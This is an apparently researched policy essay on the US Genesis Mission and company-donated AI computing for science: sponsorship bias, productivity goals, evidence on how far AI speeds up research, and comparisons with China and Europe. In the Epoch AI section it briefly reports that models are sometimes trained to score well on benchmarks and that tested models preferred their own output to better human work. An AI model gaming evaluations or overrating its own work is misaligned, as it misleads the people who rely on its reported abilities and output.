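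Nvidia's recent chips make this a practical problem. Many climate and fusion simulations need double precision, or about 16 significant digits per number, while AI models can work with far fewer. Nvidia's B300, the chip in the Allen Institute's servers, does double-precision arithmetic at about a thirtieth of the speed of the slightly older B200, because Nvidia gave priority to the low-precision arithmetic that AI needs. A climate group with free B300 time would therefore have a strong reason to replace its simulation with an AI approximation, even where the simulation is more accurate.

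Most research on how sponsors affect the choice of topics comes from medicine. Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and Bero reviewed 36 studies in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018) and found that companies favour work on products they can sell rather than, for example, questions about diet or the environment. But *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers's study of NIH grant competitions, found that it takes a lot of extra money to draw researchers far from their usual subject. Free computing will probably affect new projects and doctoral students more than established programmes.

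### Software tied to one supplier

Help from the donor can make it even harder for scientists to move their CUDA programs to other chips. In 2026 the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife gave researchers $108.3 million of computing at CoreWeave. CoreWeave runs Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has invested about $2 billion in it. Nvidia also plans to lend engineers to selected recipients for free, according to Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Foundation*. Those engineers could save a research group months, but they would also naturally tune its programs for Nvidia's hardware.

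AMD's $500 million pledge partly reduces the risk of dependence on one company's chips, because a group with credits from both companies has a reason to keep its programs working on both. Open models help too, since a scientist who downloads one can usually run it on either company's chips. Nobody seems to have measured how often donated computing changes what a laboratory buys later, so the size of this risk is largely guesswork.

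### Who chooses the projects

A donor that hands out its own credits also decides which research gets done. NAIRR reduces this problem by publishing its priorities, which include open-source tools and combining AI with simulations, and by having reviewers judge each request. The Genesis Mission does less to reduce it, because a scientist whose idea interests no company can't lead one of its large teams.

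The source of funding can also affect how research results are used and who owns them. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He, Howell and colleagues studied American university researchers whose fields suffered sudden, large cuts in federal funding. These researchers published less and were less likely to found high-tech companies. They produced more patents, but the companies that had funded the work were more likely to own them. The study is unusually good evidence because the cuts affected whole fields, so the researchers had not simply chosen to work with industry.

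Company funding is riskier when it replaces public money. If Nvidia's gift pays for projects that would not otherwise happen, the public loses little, even if the company chooses them. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether Congress protects the science budget.

### Research about the donor

The evidence of bias is strongest where a sponsor has a stake in the answer. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs, which largely ruled out the possibility that manufacturers simply sponsor better drugs. A drug looked 36% more effective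 when its maker had paid for the trial, in large part because unfavourable trials were less likely to be published.

Unlike a drug company that funds a trial of its own product, Nvidia has no stake in the results of most science done on its machines. It gains nothing if a protein binds to one molecule rather than another. But academics also study whether AMD's chips run climate models more cheaply, how much electricity data centres use and whether Nvidia abuses its market position. A department that expects another $20 million of computing from Nvidia next year may hesitate to publish results that reflect badly on the company, even if nobody there asks it to hold back.

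Computer science already relies on the companies it studies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla found that at four leading universities, more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They did not show that this changed anyone's findings, and there is no evidence that Nvidia has interfered with research it supports.

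Having several donors protects scientists who want to compare them, but it does less to counter a bias the donors share. Nvidia and AMD would both like research to conclude that science needs more GPUs, so money from outside the industry is better for studying that question. One new source is the Schmidt Science Computing Network, which NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, joined in November (NCSA, 2026).

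### Getting the promised hours

Credits don't reserve machine time, so they are of little use if the machines are full. In November 2025, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that "the clouds are sold out" and that Nvidia's installed GPUs were fully used, FedScoop reported. Computing at the largest cloud companies was still scarce and expensive in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026).

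Waiting does most harm when credits expire. The group with 162,000 GPU-hours would need to run about 19 GPUs all year to use them up. If its credits last a year and it waits six months for a place, it will need about 37 GPUs for the remaining six months, and those are harder to get. Large training runs also need many connected GPUs at the same time, so 64 single GPUs in different data centres can't replace a cluster of 64.

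A donor can protect researchers from rising prices by promising computing hours instead of dollars. The cloud company Voltage Park gave NAIRR one million hours on H100s, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). If the price of an hour rises by 25%, a $1 million credit buys 20% fewer hours, but Voltage Park's gift is still one million hours.

The NAIRR pilot's record is mildly encouraging. According to its slides, researchers were using 80% of what partners had contributed, so most donated computing does reach them. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that when a good project needs more than its chosen machine has available, the pilot tries to move it to another that can accommodate it, a fallback that a single company's credits don't offer.

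### Terms that would help

Nvidia could reduce most of these risks in its agreements with recipients.

| Risk | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Research bent towards the chips | Recipients may exchange part of the gift for other hardware or for staff |
| Software tied to Nvidia | Support for versions of programs that run on other chips; free export of data |
| Influence over projects | Independent reviewers choose, using published criteria |
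| Weaker independence | No right to see, delay or veto papers, including comparisons of chips |
| Credits that are hard to use | A fixed number of hours by chip type, a maximum wait, and extra time after any delay |

Some of these terms exist elsewhere: NAIRR publishes its priorities, and Voltage Park stated its promise in hours. It is unclear whether any agreement under Nvidia's pledge includes them. The term on publication matters because some technology companies restrict what customers can publish about their products. Oracle's database licences, for example, have long barred users from publishing performance tests without its consent.

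Some terms would cost Nvidia more than others. Letting scientists publish freely costs nothing unless the results are embarrassing. Reserving machines is expensive because a provider can't sell a GPU it is holding for a scientist. If a provider set aside 1,000 GPUs and scientists used them 70% of the time, the idle time would be worth about $16 million a year at $6.16 per GPU-hour. A provider has little reason to bear that cost unless its contract requires it.

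## Does AI speed up science enough to meet Washington's aims?

The Department of Energy says the Genesis Mission aims to "double the productivity and impact of American research and innovation within a decade". Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. The department's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) adds that critical discoveries should take months instead of years.

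Darío Gil, who directs the programme, applies the goal to "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The federal government funds only about a fifth of that, so much of the doubling would have to happen in company laboratories that the department doesn't run.

### A goal without an agreed measure

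It is unclear how the department will measure productivity. The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires yearly progress reports but doesn't define productivity. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil gave Congress four measures of success in December 2025: computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, how well the AI models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. These measures don't include discoveries, so a laboratory could do well on all four without making any.

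Kratsios proposes a different test in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026). He writes that in ten years, American researchers should feel free to pursue vital questions that they can't pursue now. That is a reasonable hope, but it can't be measured as a percentage. IFP wants the department to choose fewer challenges and set a numerical target for each, as it has for nuclear power, where it aims to halve construction schedules and cut operating costs by more than 50%. The department has instead expanded its list from 26 challenges to 33. It links its new initiative on how research works to the doubling goal, however, so a proper measure may still come.

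The result could depend on how productivity is measured. Suppose AI helps a battery laboratory publish 100 papers a year instead of 50. Its productivity has doubled if measured in papers, but a better battery may not reach a factory any sooner.

### Falling research productivity

Economists use a stricter measure, research productivity, which has been falling for decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb define it as the yearly rate of improvement in something useful divided by the number of researchers working on it. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years.

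If that trend continued, productivity in ten years would be about 59% of today's level. To double today's level by then, AI and the rest of the programme would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise have been. That requires a gain of 13% a year over the old trend, whereas 7.2% a year would be enough if productivity were otherwise flat.

The estimate depends partly on counting progress in percentages, because a 1% improvement to a very good chip is a bigger step than a 1% improvement to a poor one. A discovery can also take ten years or more to affect the economy and show up in the estimate, so officials probably couldn't use it to tell in time whether the goal had been met.

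Gil sounds much more confident than a 7.2% target would suggest. He told Congress that AI models already bring accelerations of "100x, 1,000x, 10,000x" compared with traditional systems, and in February he predicted research a hundred times as fast, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Such figures can be true of a single step, but the slower steps still hold a project back, as in the rare-earth example. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is:

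1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If simulations take up 20% of a project's time and AI makes them 1,000 times as fast, the project goes only about 1.25 times as fast. To double the project's speed, AI would have to speed up just over half of the work by that much.

### Proofs and hurricane forecasts

AI's strongest scientific results of 2026 are in mathematics. Jeannot's *AI for Science Essay* lists several from early in the year. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Another model, GPT-5.4, solved an Erdős problem with a 90-year-old technique that nobody had tried on it.

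Solutions to much more famous problems followed. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), which also covers a dispute over credit. If all the agents ran throughout, that is about 100 years of work for one agent. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

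Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer. A proof checker such as Lean tests every logical step, so a developer can let a model try thousands of approaches and keep only those that pass. The model can also learn from the passes and failures without a human marking its work. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%.

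Weather forecasting has a different advantage in its plentiful data. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on decades of global weather records and nearly 5,000 past storms, and researchers can check each new forecast against the actual storm within days. For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day position forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual location than those of the leading European physics-based system. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its average five-day error was about 165 nautical miles (305 km), less than half that of the main American weather model, Ars Technica reported.

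The model's three-day forecasts are now about as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that as of 6 September the model had predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. It only matched the official forecasts on storm strength, which depends more on small-scale processes near the storm's centre that are harder to observe.

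An extra day's warning is a large practical gain. But most research has neither a quick automatic check nor as many past cases to learn from, so these successes are a poor guide to how much AI can speed up the average laboratory.

### Output and topics across science

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), the largest study of science as a whole, finds that AI helps individual careers but may narrow research. Hao, Xu, Li and colleagues used a language model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also began leading research projects about 1.4 years earlier.

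Measured by the number of papers they publish, AI users are already well past the doubling goal, but the researchers can't tell how much of the threefold difference AI caused. They compared scientists who had chosen for themselves whether to use AI, and those with more money, bigger teams or more ambition may have been more likely to use it.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers mapped the papers, placing those with similar content close together. The AI papers covered about 4.6% less of the map. Scientists also engaged 22% less with each other's work, judging by how papers that build on the same study cite one another. This is probably because AI draws people to questions that already have plenty of data. The 4.6% difference is small, but it works against the "impact" half of Washington's goal.

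Those results mostly reflect older tools. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang, Ginsparg and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of chatbots in 2.1 million preprints, or papers posted before peer review. After authors apparently began writing with a language model, their output rose by about 36% on a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, 53% on one for biology and 60% on one for social science. However, among the AI-assisted papers, those with more complex language were less likely to get published. Polished writing was no longer a sign of good work, which makes it harder for editors and reviewers to pick out the good papers. An extra paper that adds no knowledge makes science less productive, because reviewers still have to spend time on it.

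In structural biology, the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, and that these tended to be less similar to known ones. AI can evidently widen a field too, at least when it gives experimenters better starting points.

Few good experiments have tested whether AI speeds up science. In 2024 an MIT doctoral student, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when given an AI tool. The paper attracted wide attention, but in May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data.

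### Models on real research tasks

Researchers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, but the misjudgement is a reason to distrust surveys that ask researchers how much time AI saves them.

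METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for adapting an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a big gain from one change of model, but the pilot covered a single programming task and did not compare people with AI to people without it.

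Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in October that the two leading models averaged 65% against the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. They argue that ordinary benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

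In November the group tested six models, two of them newly released. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

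AI work that scores 82% can still save a lot of time if a person can quickly find and fix the other 18%. It saves much less if the AI chose the wrong question, because the person then has to start again. Epoch AI's tasks are also desk work at one organisation, so they don't measure how well AI designs a chemistry experiment.

### The Genesis Mission's first year

The programme has so far published counts of projects, partners and computers rather than measurements of scientific gains. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a fact sheet for the first anniversary on 24 November, lists 297 projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners. That total suggests the October pledges included most of the $800 million from July. The fact sheet also lists the programme's first new AI supercomputer,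 the AMD-based Lux at Oak Ridge, which went into operation in less than a year.

The scientific benefits in the fact sheet are forecasts. According to the fact sheet, GridFM 2.0, which Brookhaven National Laboratory leads, will simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in 24 hours. But the department's aim is cheaper and more reliable electricity, which also requires someone to choose among the scenarios, get permits and build the lines.

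| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lux is running | Finished |
| 297 projects selected | Finished, though selection is not a result |
| A billion grid scenarios in a day | Forecast |
| Nuclear plants built in half the time | Target |
| Research productivity doubled | Target, with no published measure |

It is too early to expect more, because the department chose the first of these projects only in July. The first useful numbers may come in 2027, when the Phase I teams report how much AI helped them. If the department publishes those results, including the failures, they will be some of the best evidence on which fields AI speeds up. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil also rejects claims that his office is diverting research funds to the programme. Such a diversion would matter for productivity too, because a gain in one laboratory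 counts for less if another had to close to fund it.

### Institutions or capability?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions.

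If their argument holds for science, AI will produce many more proofs and programs but bring new drugs and power plants only slightly sooner. Researchers at universities that still base promotions on the number of papers will use AI to produce more papers. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warned in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI could increase the production of papers without increasing progress.

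In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had expected this to take much longer, but changed position largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. There are signs of similar progress in physics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open theoretical problems.

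The two sides disagree mainly about whether skill at problems with easily checked answers carries over to the rest of research. If a model that can prove a famous theorem can also learn which experiments are worth running, Patel's forecast looks plausible, and the gap that Epoch AI found should close within a year or two. The gap should last longer if research judgement needs feedback that only slow experiments provide. Theoretical physics is weak evidence for either side, because its problems are often nearly as easy to check as those in mathematics.

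Even if Patel is right about AI's abilities, Kapoor and colleagues could still be right about the pace of progress. Even a brilliant AI would need a laboratory to test its chemistry and patients who agree to join its medical trials. Their argument would weaken if AI also took over much of the administrative work. The Genesis Mission is trying this in nuclear power, where it aims to use AI to help with licensing as well as design.

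### Laboratories, trials and staff

Experiments limit the gain most directly. Parolari (2026) reports in *La IA acaba de cruzar una frontera de la biología* that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested 285 of them, and 16 (5.6%) worked. That rate isn't far below the 9% of problems on which OpenAI's model made progress, but checking a virus requires building its DNA and growing it in bacteria. Ten times as many designs would need roughly ten times as much laboratory work, unless the designs also got better.

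Robots could help, but they attract far less money than computing. In October the Department of Energy announced $30 million over three years for four robotic laboratory projects. Adding the NSF's $400 million for remotely run laboratories brings the total to $430 million, less than a fifth of the companies' $2.4 billion.

Medical trials are even slower. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, and had a candidate for development in about 18 months. More than four years then passed before the company published encouraging results from a trial with 71 patients, and larger trials still have to follow. If a drug normally takes four years to design and eight to test and approve, halving the design time cuts the total from twelve years to ten.

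AI could do more by choosing better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better predictions raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as it does now. This is probably the most realistic way for medicine to double its productivity, but confirming the improvement would take most of a decade of trials.

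The supply of specialists also limits how much AI can speed up science. Gil wants to prepare data for AI "discipline by discipline and field by field," which takes people who know what errors each instrument produces. By *Science* magazine's count, more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science and related fields left the federal government in 2025. IFP says AI will speed up some fields more than others, because some lack the data or instruments it needs.

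### What "national leadership" could mean

Huang's case for the pledge depends on American leadership, which could mean leadership in discoveries, industry or computing. The United States is ahead of China only in computing. The table measures discoveries with the Nature Index, which divides credit for papers in leading science journals among countries. It measures industry with the International Federation of Robotics' count of new factory robots, and computing with Epoch AI's data on large AI computing clusters.

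| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries: credit for papers in leading journals, 2024 | 22,083 | 32,122 |
| Industry: factory robots installed, 2024 | about 34,000 | about 295,000 |
| Computing: share of known AI cluster capacity, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |

Each measure is crude. The Nature Index counts papers rather than breakthroughs, robot numbers are a poor guide to software or medicine, and Epoch AI's data cover only a small part of the world's clusters. But other evidence fits the same pattern. American companies have the strongest AI models, with China's best open models some months behind. The think tank CSIS finds that China matches or outpaces the United States in publications, research facilities, talent and AI platforms for discovery. IFP notes that China recently built the world's most powerful supercomputer based on conventional processors, so America's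 lead in computing isn't complete.

A computing lead doesn't automatically become a lead in discoveries, because American scientists publish most of what they find. A Chinese mathematician can read a new proof on the day it appears, and Chinese laboratories can run the open AI models that American ones use. AI might therefore most help countries that already have the factories and laboratories to test its suggestions, which would favour China in materials and manufacturing.

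China's spending on research and development is also growing. It rose 8.3% in 2024, to about 3.6 trillion yuan (roughly $500 billion), and at that rate would double in less than nine years. Even if the United States doubled its research productivity on schedule, it might do little more than keep pace with China.

### Chinese and European spending on AI for science

China does not publish a total for AI in science that can be compared with the $5 billion Genesis figure, so its spending could easily be larger or smaller than America's. The State Council, China's cabinet, put science first among six areas in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. The central government's science and technology budget rose 10% that year to 398 billion yuan, or about $55 billion, but this covers all fields. A national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, is mainly for companies.

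The European Union is more open about its figures, which are small. In November 2025 it started a €107 million pilot called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) to pool computing, data and researchers. The European Commission also set aside €600 million from its research programme to give scientists access to computing. It wants to double that programme's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion, though only part of that would go to science.

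Europe's larger plans are for computing in general. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it planned seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Scientists will have to share the centres with companies. The RAISE pilot, at roughly $125 million, is smaller than Anthropic's pledge to the Genesis Mission.
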